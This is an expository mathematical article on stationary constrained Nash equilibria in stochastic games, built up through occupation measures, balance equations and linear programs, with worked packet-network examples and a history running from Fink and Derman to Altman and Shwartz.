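# Existence of stationary Nash equilibria in stochastic games by linear programming over occupation measures

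## Stochastic games, stationary strategies and constraints

A stochastic game models several decision-makers who act repeatedly in a shared environment that changes at random. At each stage, the game is in some state and every player picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's cost at that stage and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 for two players with opposed interests. Researchers have since used them to model firms that compete for a market over many periods and users who share a communication network. With only one player, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty.

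The basic question is whether such a game has an equilibrium, meaning a strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Ideally, these strategies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. Finite games with discounted costs have been known since 1964 to have a stationary equilibrium, but the 1964 proof fails when players must also keep some long-run costs below fixed limits. In 2000, Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz gave a different proof that handles these limits. They wrote each player's problem as a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and obtained an equilibrium as a fixed point of the solution sets of these programs.

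### The model

The finite version of the game has n players, finitely many states s and, in each state, finitely many actions a_i for each player i. If the players choose the actions a = (a_1, …, a_n) in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and player i incurs the costs c_i^0(s, a), c_i^1(s, a), …, c_i^L(s, a). Each player wants to minimize cost 0 and only has to keep the others within limits. The first state comes from a fixed distribution η. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2021) uses the same objects but allows countably many states.

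The history at stage t consists of all earlier states and actions, together with the current state. A general strategy gives a player's action probabilities for every possible history. With such a strategy, a player can punish a rival for a past action, alternate between two actions, or count how often a rival has done something. A stationary strategy u_i depends only on the current state, so it is a table of probabilities u_i(a_i | s). With ten states and three actions in each, the table has twenty free numbers, whereas the number of possible histories grows without bound as the game continues. Players randomise independently. A profile u = (u_1, …, u_n) has one strategy for each player, and u_−i denotes the strategies of everyone except player i.

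There are two usual ways to turn a stream of costs into one number. The discounted cost, with a discount factor α between 0 and 1, is

C_i^k(u) = (1 − α) · E Σ_t α^(t−1) c_i^k(s_t, a_t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

where E is the expected value under η and u. The factor 1 − α makes the weights add up to one, so a cost of 5 at every stage has a discounted cost of 5. With α = 0.9 the first stage has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and the first ten together about 0.65. The average cost is instead the limit, as T grows, of the expected cost per stage over the first T stages. Here any finite stretch at the beginning counts for nothing. Average costs are harder to handle: Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008), in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*, recall that equilibrium strategies in stochastic games must in general depend on the whole history, unless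 the game has some special structure.

### Equilibrium when players have limits

In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash (1950) studied games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. His notion of equilibrium carries over directly to stochastic games. A profile u is a Nash equilibrium if no player i has a strategy v_i with C_i^0(u_−i, v_i) < C_i^0(u). The deviation v_i may be any strategy, including one that uses the whole history, so no player in a stationary equilibrium can gain by using the history.

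Each player i now also has limits V_i^k and must satisfy C_i^k(u) ≤ V_i^k for k = 1, …, L. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, every player meets its own limits and, as Altman and colleagues put it, any deviation by a single player either violates that player's own constraints or does not lower its cost C_i^0. A deviation that pushes another player over a limit is still allowed, provided the deviating player meets its own limits.

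Jaśkiewicz and Nowak mention an audio application on a network that minimizes its signal loss subject to a maximum delay. Suppose, for example, that two applications share a queue. The state is the number of packets in the queue, and each application decides at every stage whether to send its next packet or drop it. Cost 0 counts dropped packets and cost 1 measures delay. An application that sends everything drops nothing, but it lengthens the queue for both. If the second application sends more, the first one's delay also rises, and a strategy that used to meet its delay limit may now exceed it. So the set of strategies available to one player depends on the other's strategy.

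A player's constraints need not depend on the other players' strategies. In the wireless example of Altman and colleagues, each mobile terminal chooses its transmission power to get as much information as possible to a base station, where the other terminals' signals cause interference. Each terminal has a limit on its own average power, so the other terminals affect its payoff from a strategy but not whether the strategy is allowed.

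### Kakutani's fixed-point theorem

The best-response map assigns to each profile u the set of profiles w in which each w_i is a best response to u_−i. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when it belongs to its own set, so proving existence requires a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps. The usual one is Kakutani's, which Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, traces to a lemma in von Neumann's 1937 work on economic growth. In 1941 Kakutani recast the lemma as a fixed-point theorem and applied it to games between two players with opposed interests. Nash used it in 1950 for games with any number of players.

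Let D be a non-empty, compact (closed and bounded), convex subset of a Euclidean space. Let F assign to each point x of D a non-empty, convex subset F(x) of D. Suppose F has a closed graph, meaning that if x_m tends to x, y_m tends to y, and each y_m lies in F(x_m), then y lies in F(x). Then some point x of D lies in F(x).

A one-dimensional example shows why the sets must be convex. Let D be the interval from 0 to 1, and let F(x) = {1} for x below ½, F(x) = {0} for x above ½, and F(½) = {0, 1}. The graph is closed, but it never meets the diagonal, so there is no fixed point. If F(½) is instead the whole interval, ½ is a fixed point. In a game, randomisation makes the sets convex, because a player who is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between all mixtures of them. The graph must also be closed. If F(½) = {0}, all the values are convex, but the graph is missing the limit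 point (½, 1) and there is again no fixed point.

### The classical proof without constraints

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, applied Kakutani's theorem to discounted games with finitely many states and actions. Fix the stationary strategies u_−i of the others. Their tables of probabilities then merely alter the expected costs and the transition odds of player i's own actions, which leaves player i with a Markov decision process. Let v_i(s) be the lowest discounted cost that it can achieve from a start in s. These numbers satisfy Bellman's equation,

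v_i(s) = min over y of { (1 − α) c_i^0(s, u_−i, y) + α Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, u_−i, y) v_i(s′) },

where y runs over the probability distributions on player i's actions in state s. (Fink leaves out the factor 1 − α, which changes only the scale, and lets each player have its own discount factor.)

If two candidate functions v_i differ by at most d in every state, the right-hand sides differ by at most αd, so repeated substitution converges to a single solution. Once v_i is known, the expression in braces is linear in y, so the y that minimise it in state s are exactly the mixtures of the minimising actions there. A stationary strategy that uses only minimising actions in every state is a best response. Any mixture of the tables of two such strategies also uses only minimising actions, which gives the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires. Fink also showed that v_i varies continuously with the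 others' strategies, which implies the closed graph. The domain is the set of all stationary profiles, which is compact and convex because it is a product of finitely many sets of probability vectors. So a fixed point exists, and it is a stationary equilibrium.

Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964), printed directly after Fink's paper in the same Hiroshima journal, treated compact and possibly infinite sets of actions. Payoffs are not discounted, but their totals stay finite because the game stops at each stage with at least some fixed positive probability. Takahashi looked for a fixed point in values and strategies together. The map takes a guess at both to the best values that each player can get by optimising one stage ahead, and to the strategies that attain them. A fixed point of this map satisfies Bellman's equation. Probability distributions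 over infinitely many actions do not fit into a Euclidean space, so Takahashi used the extension of Kakutani's theorem by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg.

### Why a limit on a discounted sum closes this route

Fink remarked that the same proof works if the players must choose from a closed convex subset of their strategies, and that it therefore covers "constrained games". This allows a rule such as "in state s, never use this action with probability above one half", but not a limit on a discounted sum, because the minimisation in Bellman's equation is done separately in each state and a discounted sum depends on play across states.

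Under a constraint, the optimal action in one state can depend on how likely the game was to start in another, even if play never moves between them. For example, suppose there is one player and two states, A and B, and the player can never leave the state it starts in. In either state it can wait, with a delay of 1 and no loss, or drop its packet, with no delay and a loss of 1 in A or 3 in B. Without a constraint, it always waits. Now suppose the expected discounted delay must be at most ½. If the game is equally likely to start in A or B, the player should always wait in B, where dropping a packet causes a greater loss, and never wait in A, because waiting in B uses the whole delay allowance. If the game is certain to start in A, the player should wait there half the time. If it starts in B with probability ¼ and otherwise in A, the player should always wait in B and wait a third of the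 time in A.

Osogami and Morimura state that for the ordinary expected cost there is an optimal policy that does not depend on the initial state, but that under some constraints the optimal policy does depend on it. According to *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025), this dependence is why one must solve a constrained problem again whenever the initial distribution changes.

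The example also conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from the current state. If the starting state is drawn with equal probability from A and B and turns out to be A, the plan drops every packet, but a player who started in A under the same limit would wait half the time. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found that limits on expected long-run frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates the principle, and that limits on each realised path avoid this. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, answered that a form of the principle survives if the constraint changes at later states. In the example, the delay limit would become 0 in A and 1 in B, which averages to ½. This restores consistency, but the right way to divide the allowance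 between the states depends on η and on the whole problem.

A separate difficulty is that Kakutani's theorem requires each player's set of best responses to be convex, and a constraint can make it non-convex. Suppose a player moves from its first state to a second with probability x, takes a costly action there with probability y, and incurs no further cost after that. Its discounted cost is proportional to xy, and a limit on that cost may amount to xy ≤ ¼. The strategies (x, y) = (1, ¼) and (¼, 1) both satisfy this limit, but their midpoint (⅝, ⅝) does not, because 25/64 > ¼. If all feasible strategies are equally good, the set of best responses is this same non-convex set, so the theorem does not apply.

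### Altman and Shwartz, and Debreu before them

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak trace the one-player theory of such constraints to a 1965 paper by Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, and credit Lodewijk Kallenberg with developing it for finite state spaces. By 2000, there was less theory for games. Altman and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Nahum Shimkin for two players with opposed interests and average-cost constraints, in which the equilibrium strategies are highly non-stationary.

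Altman and Shwartz proved that, under suitable conditions, stationary constrained equilibria exist in games with finitely many states and actions, for both discounted and average costs. The players jointly control one state process, and each sees the state and everyone's past actions. The proof still uses Kakutani's theorem to find a fixed point, but applies it to occupation measures, which are the discounted or long-run shares of time spent in each state-action pair. A limit on a long-run cost is a linear inequality in these measures. The proof also has to control how a player's best responses change with the others' strategies, since the set of feasible choices now changes too.

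Gérard Debreu studied feasible sets of this kind in 1952, for games without states, in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (reprinted in 2013). The other agents' actions determine the subset from which each agent may choose, and an equilibrium is a situation in which everyone's action is allowed and nobody prefers another allowed one. Debreu and Arrow (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, called such a system an abstract economy. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, explain it with the example of a shopper whose budget depends on wages and prices that other people's decisions help to set.

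Stated for costs, Debreu's theorem requires compact convex sets of choices and continuous costs such that a mixture of two of a player's choices never costs the player more than the worse of the two. The feasible sets must be non-empty and convex, and they must vary continuously. This means that limits of feasible choices must be feasible in the limit (upper semicontinuity), and that every choice feasible in the limit must itself be a limit of feasible choices (lower semicontinuity). Dasgupta and Maskin single out the use of lower semicontinuity as the new part of the proof. Suppose a sequence of best responses converged to a choice that was not a best response. Then some better choice would be feasible in the limit, and late in the sequence there would be feasible choices near it that cost less than the supposed best responses.

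Altman and colleagues point out that, when each player controls its own state process, one could treat the linear programs as a one-shot game and get the equilibrium from Debreu's theorem. The continuity of the feasible sets would then follow from the Slater condition, which assumes that every player can stay strictly within its limits. For the same purpose, Altman and Shwartz instead used a 1967 theorem by George Dantzig, Jon Folkman and Norman Shapiro on how the solutions of an optimisation problem change with its data.

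## One decision-maker: the linear program over occupation measures

With only one player, we can drop the index i, and the game is a constrained Markov decision process in which the player minimises the long-run cost C^0 while keeping C^1, …, C^L within the limits V^1, …, V^L. The limits caused difficulties for Fink's proof because they link the states and can make the set of feasible strategies non-convex. Both difficulties come from describing a strategy by its table u(a | s), which gives the player's behaviour in each state but not how often the player is there. An occupation measure includes both pieces of information, and every long-run cost is linear in it.

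### The discounted occupation measure

Suppose the player uses some strategy, possibly one that depends on the whole history. Its discounted occupation measure assigns to each state s and action a the number

z(s, a) = (1 − α) Σ_t α^(t−1) P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

where P is the probability under η and the strategy. The weights are those of the discounted cost, so the numbers z(s, a) are non-negative and add up to one. As Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, recall, one can also treat discounting as a random end to the process. If play stops after each stage with probability 1 − α, then z(s, a) is the probability that the player is in s and takes a at the last stage.

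For example, take a single state with two actions, a and b, and a player who alternates between them, starting with a. The odd stages have total weight (1 − α)(1 + α² + α⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.9, the measure gives weight of about 0.526 to a and 0.474 to b.

The expected cost at stage t is the sum of c^k(s, a) P(s_t = s, a_t = a) over all pairs. Multiplying by (1 − α)α^(t−1) and adding up the stages gives

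C^k = Σ_(s,a) c^k(s, a) z(s, a).

So two strategies with the same occupation measure have the same discounted cost for every cost function, and the limit C^k ≤ V^k is a single linear inequality in z. In the earlier example, the non-convex limit xy ≤ ¼ applied to the probability of reaching the second state and taking the costly action there. Up to a constant factor, this probability is the coordinate of z for that state and action, so the limit is an upper bound on one coordinate.

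### The balance equations

Not every probability distribution on state-action pairs is an occupation measure, because the time spent in a state depends on what the player did before. Let z(s) be the total weight on state s, that is, the sum of z(s, a) over its actions. The first stage contributes (1 − α)η(s) to it. At any later stage the player has arrived from some pair (s′, a), so

P(s_(t+1) = s) = Σ_(s′,a) p(s | s′, a) P(s_t = s′, a_t = a).

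Multiplying both sides by (1 − α)α^t, summing over t and adding the first stage gives the balance equations

z(s) = (1 − α) η(s) + α Σ_(s′,a) p(s | s′, a) z(s′, a), one for each state s.

The weight on a state equals the weight that flows into it, partly from the initial distribution and partly from the previous stage. The derivation works for every strategy, including history-dependent ones, because the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Adding the equations over all s shows that the total weight equals 1 − α plus α times itself, so it must be one, and no separate constraint is needed.

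### From a measure back to a strategy

Now start from the other end, with any non-negative numbers z(s, a) that satisfy the balance equations. Define a stationary strategy by

u(a | s) = z(s, a) / z(s).

It remains to show that the occupation measure of u is z itself. Let P_u(s | s′) be the probability of moving from s′ to s under u, which is the sum of u(a | s′) p(s | s′, a) over the actions a. Since z(s′, a) = z(s′) u(a | s′), the balance equations become

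z(s) = (1 − α) η(s) + α Σ_s′ z(s′) P_u(s | s′).

We substitute this equation into its own right-hand side m − 1 times. The terms containing η add up to (1 − α) Σ α^(t−1) P(s_t = s) over the first m stages, where P is the probability under u. The remaining term contains z and is at most α^m, since z has total weight one and moving weight between states doesn't increase the total. This term goes to zero as m grows, so z(s) is the discounted share of time spent in s under u. Multiplying by u(a | s) gives z(s, a), as required.

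If z(s) = 0, the ratio is undefined, but any action probabilities can be used in state s because play under u never reaches it. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak avoid this ambiguity by first assuming that η gives every state positive probability. Then z(s) ≥ (1 − α)η(s) > 0 for every s, so the measure determines the strategy uniquely.

### Memory gains nothing

Together, the two directions show that the player never needs to look at the history. The occupation measure z of any strategy satisfies the balance equations, so the stationary strategy u computed from z also has occupation measure z, and therefore the same value of C^0 and of every constrained cost. In the example with one state, the player who alternates between a and b can instead choose a with probability 0.526 at every stage.

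Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, proved this for countably many states and compact sets of actions, with an argument that compares the two strategies directly. Let f be any bounded cost, let g(s) be the discounted cost of using u from state s onwards, and let

d(s, a) = (1 − α) f(s, a) + α Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) − g(s).

The quantity d(s, a) is the change in cost if the player takes action a once in state s and uses u from then on. Suppose the player follows the original strategy for some number of stages and then switches to u. Delaying the switch by one stage, so that the player also follows the original strategy at stage t, changes the expected cost by α^(t−1) times the expected value of d(s_t, a_t). The sum of these changes over all t is the difference in cost between the original strategy and u, and it equals Σ z(s, a) d(s, a) divided by 1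 − α. This sum is zero because z(s, a) = z(s) u(a | s) and, in each state s, the average of d(s, a) over actions chosen with probabilities u(a | s) is zero. The original strategy therefore has the same total cost as u, although it may do better than u at some stages and worse at others.

By the classical Derman–Strauch lemma, as Piunovskiy and Zhang state it, for any strategy there is one that depends only on the current state and the stage number and gives every state-action pair the same probability at every stage as the original does. The player who alternates already uses such a strategy. A stationary strategy generally matches only the discounted sums of these probabilities.

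The measure also determines only expected costs. Suppose action a costs 1 and action b costs nothing. The total discounted cost is then fixed for the player who alternates, but random with the same mean for the player who randomises. A limit on the probability that the total exceeds some threshold could therefore allow one strategy and exclude the other. This difference does not matter here because all the constraints are on expected costs.

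### The constrained linear program

The player's problem is now to choose numbers z(s, a), one for each state-action pair, so as to

minimise Σ_(s,a) c^0(s, a) z(s, a)

subject to

Σ_(s,a) c^k(s, a) z(s, a) ≤ V^k for k = 1, …, L,

z(s) = (1 − α) η(s) + α Σ_(s′,a) p(s | s′, a) z(s′, a) for every s,

z(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

With ten states and three actions in each, the program has thirty unknowns and ten balance equations. If any strategy meets the limits, the program has a feasible point. The feasible set is also closed and bounded, so an optimal solution z exists, and the strategy u(a | s) = z(s, a)/z(s) is optimal among all strategies.

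In the earlier example of waiting and dropping packets, the player can never leave its initial state, so the balance equations reduce to z(A) = η(A) and z(B) = η(B). The loss is z(A, drop) + 3z(B, drop), and the delay limit is z(A, wait) + z(B, wait) ≤ ½. Suppose the game starts in B with probability ¼. Dropping in B adds three times as much loss as dropping in A, so the optimal solution has z(B, wait) = ¼, which leaves ¼ of the delay limit for z(A, wait). The total weight on A is ¾, so u(wait | A) = ¼ ÷ ¾ = ⅓, as before. The optimal strategy depends on the initial distribution because η appears on the right-hand side of the balance equations.

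Linear programming duality connects the program to Bellman's equation. There is a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 for each limit such that every optimal z also minimises the combined cost c^0 + Σ λ_k c^k without limits, and Bellman's equation applies to that problem. In the example the multiplier on delay is 1. Waiting then costs 1 in both states, while dropping costs 1 in A and 3 in B, so the player should wait in B and is indifferent in A. The player must also use the delay allowance exactly, which means waiting in A a third of the time. Always waiting there would exceed the limit. Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* lists problems with limits on secondary costs among those where dynamic programming is infeasible or awkward.

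### How many states need randomisation

Without constraints, a Markov decision process has an optimal strategy that never randomises. Each constraint can make it necessary to randomise in at most one more state. This follows from counting the equations in the linear program.

Adding a non-negative slack variable, which measures the unused part of the allowance, turns each limit into an equation. The program then has L equations for the limits and one balance equation per state. If a linear program over a bounded set has an optimal solution, it has one at a vertex, where there are at most as many positive unknowns as equations. If every state has positive weight, each needs at least one positive z(s, a). That leaves at most L other positive unknowns, so the player randomises in at most L states. The same bound holds if some states have zero weight, because such a state has no positive unknowns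 and its balance equation, which involves none either, drops out. A limit that is not tight has a positive slack variable, which is one of the L other positive unknowns and so leaves one fewer for additional actions. Therefore only tight limits can make randomisation necessary.

Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved the bound for average costs, assuming finitely many states and actions and, under every strategy that does not randomise, a single recurrent class (a set of states that the process eventually enters, never leaves and keeps revisiting). *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extended it to countably many states. For discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal stationary strategy uses at most M more actions than a strategy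 without randomisation. Counting actions makes the bound slightly more precise, since a state in which the player mixes three actions accounts for two of the extra actions.

There is a geometric version too. Borkar showed that the occupation measures form a compact convex set whose extreme points, the points that are not mixtures of others, come from stationary strategies without randomisation. For finite games this set is a polytope. Each of the L limits cuts it with a hyperplane, and any vertex of what remains lies on a face of dimension at most L of the original polytope, so it is a mixture of at most L + 1 occupation measures of non-randomised strategies. Piunovskiy and Zhang proved a bound of this form for total costs without discounting, in models with an absorbing state and possibly a continuum of other states. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward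 MDPs*, studied when one can split a randomised strategy in this way.

In the packet example with η(B) = ¼, the player can also implement the mixture by tossing a biased coin once before the start. With probability ⅓ it always waits, and with probability ⅔ it waits in B and drops in A. This has the same occupation measure as randomising in A at every stage. Under the first plan, however, the delay is 1, twice the limit, so the constraint holds only on average over the coin toss.

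If no single state ever has positive probability, as when the state is continuously distributed, randomisation can become unnecessary. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, proved that, in a class of models that includes discounted ones, stationary strategies without randomisation then achieve every combination of expected costs that any strategy can achieve. The player can use one action in some states and another in similar states nearby, instead of mixing the two in one state. This may not be possible in a finite game, where a single state can carry a large part of the weight.

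### The average-cost version

For average costs, z(s, a) is the long-run share of stages at which the player is in s and takes a:

z(s, a) = lim (1/T) Σ P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 1, …, T, as T grows.

The expected share of time in s over stages 1 to T differs by at most 1/T from the share over stages 2 to T + 1, and the second share is the inflow from the pairs at stages 1 to T. In the limit, this gives

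z(s) = Σ_(s′,a) p(s | s′, a) z(s′, a) for every s, and Σ_(s,a) z(s, a) = 1.

These are the discounted equations with α = 1. The initial distribution drops out, and a separate equation must now fix the total weight, because any multiple of a solution would satisfy the other equations. The objective and the limits keep their form, so the average-cost program has the same structure as the discounted one.

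A player who uses the history can make the limit fail to exist, for example by alternating between two actions in longer and longer blocks. Altman and colleagues therefore define the average cost as an upper limit, the largest value that the running averages approach again and again. The shares of time over the first T stages have at least one limit point, and each limit point satisfies the balance equations. Each of its L + 1 costs is at most the corresponding upper limit. So a stationary strategy with that limit point as its occupation measure would do at least as well as the original strategy.

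It is less certain than under discounting that the strategy u read off z has occupation measure z. The balance equations make the weights z(s) an invariant distribution of the process under u, so if the state has this distribution at one stage, it also has it at the next. If the process has a single recurrent class, there is only one invariant distribution, and the long-run share of time spent in each state converges to it from every initial state. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, showed that under a condition of this kind, stationary strategies achieve all possible long-run frequencies even with countably many states, as long as the frequencies still add up to one.

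With several recurrent classes, a constrained player may have no optimal stationary strategy. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, gives an example with three states. The process never leaves state 2. From state 1 the player moves to either 2 or 3, and in state 3 it can stay or move to 2. The game starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. The player wants to maximize the fraction of time it spends in state 2, which may not exceed 1/2. A stationary strategy that leaves state 3 with any positive probability ends up in state 2 for certain, which exceeds the limit. One that never leaves state 3 spends at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16 of the time in state 2. A strategy that depends on the stage as well as the state can reach exactly 1/2. The player moves from 1 to 2 and, if it starts in 3, moves to 2 with probability 1/9 at the first stage and never afterwards.

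Under discounting, the player could get the same effect with a stationary strategy. With α = 0.9, a player who starts in state 3 and moves to state 2 with probability about 0.014 at each stage spends 8/9 of its discounted time in state 3. As α approaches 1, the required probability tends to zero, and at zero the player never leaves state 3. Kallenberg notes that constrained discounted problems always have a stationary optimal strategy.

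### From Derman to Altman

Kallenberg traces linear programs for Markov decision processes to 1960, when d'Epenoux treated discounted costs and De Ghellinck and Manne treated average costs for processes in which every state keeps recurring. He regards the chapter on state-action frequencies and constraints in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* as the starting point for constrained problems. Derman showed that, with a single recurrent class, the frequencies that stationary strategies can achieve are exactly the solutions of the average-cost balance equations, so the linear program solves the constrained problem.

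In 1968, Denardo and Fox proposed a larger program for the case of several recurrent classes. It keeps the average-cost balance equations and adds a second set of unknowns y(s, a), which link the long-run weights to the initial distribution. Derman's remark that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of this program led Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg to work on it from 1976. They later added the limits and showed that the program then has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, although the optimal strategy may have to depend on the stage, as in the three-state example.

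Borkar's 1988 paper extended the theory from finite programs to convex sets of measures, for problems with countably many states. Borkar used the geometry of these sets to reprove the standard existence theorems for optimal strategies, and hoped that convex analysis would help with problems with several criteria or constraints. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* then treated constrained discounted problems with countably many states and actions through a linear program with countably many variables. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* collected this theory, and Altman and Shwartz published their extension to games a year later.

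### Optimal strategies on a curve, optimal measures on a segment

A small example with average costs shows why the change from strategies to measures matters for a fixed-point argument. There are two states, A and B, and in each the player can stay or switch to the other. It switches with probability p in A and with probability q in B. In the long run, it must switch from A to B as often as from B to A, so z(A)p = z(B)q. This gives z(A) = q/(p + q) and z(B) = p/(p + q), and the rate of switches from A to B is pq/(p + q) per stage. (The case p = q = 0 is set aside, since the process then splits into two classes and the player stays wherever it started.)

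Suppose the player wants this rate to be as high as possible, but it must not exceed ⅓. Switching at every stage would give a rate of ½, so the limit binds. The optimal strategies are those with a rate of exactly ⅓. They form the curve 1/p + 1/q = 3 from (p, q) = (1, ½) to (½, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between these endpoints, (¾, ¾), has a rate of (9/16) ÷ (3/2) = ⅜, which exceeds the limit.

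The occupation measures of the two endpoints and of their average are:

| | A, switch | A, stay | B, switch | B, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = ½ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| p = ½, q = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average of the two measures | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

In the averaged measure, each state has a total weight of ½, so the player switches with probability ⅓ ÷ ½ = ⅔ in both states. The pair p = q = ⅔ has a rate of (4/9) ÷ (4/3) = ⅓, which equals the limit. Averaging the measures gives a different result from averaging the strategies because it weights each strategy by the time it spends in each state. The first strategy spends a third of the time in A and always switches there, while the second spends two thirds of the time in A and switches there with probability ½. The weighted average of the switching probabilities in A is therefore ⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · ½ = ⅔, whereas the unweighted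 average is ¾.

The balance equations require z(A, switch) = z(B, switch). At an optimum both equal ⅓, and the remaining ⅓ can be split in any proportion between staying in A and staying in B, so the optimal measures form a line segment. At its endpoints, which are vertices of the program's feasible set, the player randomises in only one state, consistent with the bound for a single constraint. At every other point on the segment, the player randomises in both states.

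The optimal solutions of any linear program form a convex set, because a weighted average of two optimal solutions satisfies the same linear constraints and has the same objective value. Kakutani's theorem requires sets of best responses to be convex, and the set of optimal occupation measures is convex even when the corresponding strategies lie on a curve.

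## A player's best response as a linear program

Once all the other players fix stationary strategies, player i faces the same kind of problem as the single decision-maker above, except that its transition probabilities and costs, and therefore its linear program, depend on those strategies.

### Averaging out the other players

Suppose player i takes action a_i in state s while every other player j randomises according to u_j(· | s). The players randomise independently, so the others choose the combination a_−i with probability Π_(j≠i) u_j(a_j | s). Averaging over all such combinations gives player i's transition probabilities

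p(s′ | s, u_−i, a_i) = Σ_(a_−i) [Π_(j≠i) u_j(a_j | s)] p(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i)

and its costs

c_i^k(s, u_−i, a_i) = Σ_(a_−i) [Π_(j≠i) u_j(a_j | s)] c_i^k(s, a_i, a_−i) for k = 0, 1, …, L.

Fink's version of Bellman's equation already contains these averages for cost 0. With constraints, the other L costs need the same treatment.

For these numbers to define a Markov decision process, the next state must depend on the past only through the current state and player i's own action. This holds because the others' action probabilities depend only on s, not on earlier play or player i's simultaneous action. Player i also sees the others' past actions, but once the current state is known, they don't help predict the future. So, as Jaśkiewicz and Nowak remark, player i acts as the decision-maker in a constrained Markov decision process with the averaged transitions and costs.

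### The program

Let z_i(s, a_i) be the discounted share of time in which the game is in state s and player i takes action a_i, and let z_i(s) be its sum over a_i. Player i's best responses to u_−i are the solutions of the following program:

minimise Σ_(s,a_i) c_i^0(s, u_−i, a_i) z_i(s, a_i)

subject to

Σ_(s,a_i) c_i^k(s, u_−i, a_i) z_i(s, a_i) ≤ V_i^k for k = 1, …, L,

z_i(s) = (1 − α) η(s) + α Σ_(s′,a_i) p(s | s′, u_−i, a_i) z_i(s′, a_i) for every s,

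z_i(s, a_i) ≥ 0 for every s and a_i.

Dividing z_i(s, a_i) by z_i(s) turns a solution back into a stationary strategy, as before. The number of unknowns doesn't depend on the number of players, since additional players only add terms to the averages.

The other players' strategies affect the coefficients in the objective, the limits and the balance equations, but not V_i^k, η or α. In an ordinary one-shot game, a player always chooses from the same set of probability vectors, and the others' strategies change only the cost of each choice. Here, the others' strategies also change the feasible polytope through the balance equations, even if there are no limits.

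The drawback of working with occupation measures is that a player's feasible set depends on the other players' strategies. By contrast, a player can use any table of action probabilities whatever the others do, so without further limits that set is fixed. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) compares these two representations of a strategy in a game with two players, two states and two actions. As in the earlier switching example, one player's best responses form a convex set when written as occupation measures but not when written as action probabilities.

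### Two applications on one link

Suppose two applications share a link that is either clear or busy, and at every stage each one sends its packet or drops it. The link starts clear. At the next stage it is busy with probability 1 if both send, ½ if only one sends, and 0 if neither does. Dropping a packet is a loss of 1, and sending on a clear link causes no loss or delay. Sending on a busy link causes a delay of 1 if the rival drops its packet. If the rival sends too, the delay is 2 and the packet is lost with probability ½, an expected loss of ½. Player 1 minimises its discounted loss and must keep its discounted delay at or below 0.1, with α = ½.

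Let z_1(send) be player 1's total weight on sending. If the rival always drops, the link becomes busy only after player 1 sends, and then with probability ½, so z_1(busy) = ½ · ½ · z_1(send). If the rival always sends, the link becomes busy with probability 1 after player 1 sends and with probability ½ after player 1 drops, so the right-hand side increases by ¼.

| | Rival always drops | Rival always sends |
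|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from sending on a busy link | 0 | ½ |
| Delay from sending on a busy link | 1 | 2 |
| Balance equation for the busy state | z_1(busy) = ¼ z_1(send) | z_1(busy) = ¼ + ¼ z_1(send) |
| Best response on a clear link | always send | always send |
| Best response on a busy link | send with probability 5/11 | send with probability 5/41 |
| Resulting weight on the busy state | 0.22 | 0.41 |
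| Resulting loss | 0.12 | 0.385 |

No measure satisfies both balance equations, so the two feasible polytopes are disjoint. In both cases, player 1 sends whenever the link is clear and uses up its delay allowance by sending on the busy link. That sending can have weight 0.1 if the rival drops, but only 0.05 if the rival sends.

If player 1 keeps its first strategy after the rival switches to sending, the weight on the busy state doubles from 0.22 to 0.44. Each delay is also twice as long, so the total delay is 0.4, four times the limit.

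### Deviations that use the history

The program optimises over stationary strategies, but a constrained equilibrium must also withstand deviations that use the whole history. Suppose the others play u_−i and player i switches to a history-dependent strategy v_i that meets its limits. Because the others' actions depend only on the current state, player i's expected cost k at stage t is

Σ_(s,a_i) c_i^k(s, u_−i, a_i) P(s_t = s, a_(i,t) = a_i),

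where a_(i,t) is its action at that stage. The occupation measure of v_i therefore determines all its costs and, as with a single decision-maker, some stationary strategy has the same measure. If v_i is feasible and profitable, this stationary strategy is too.

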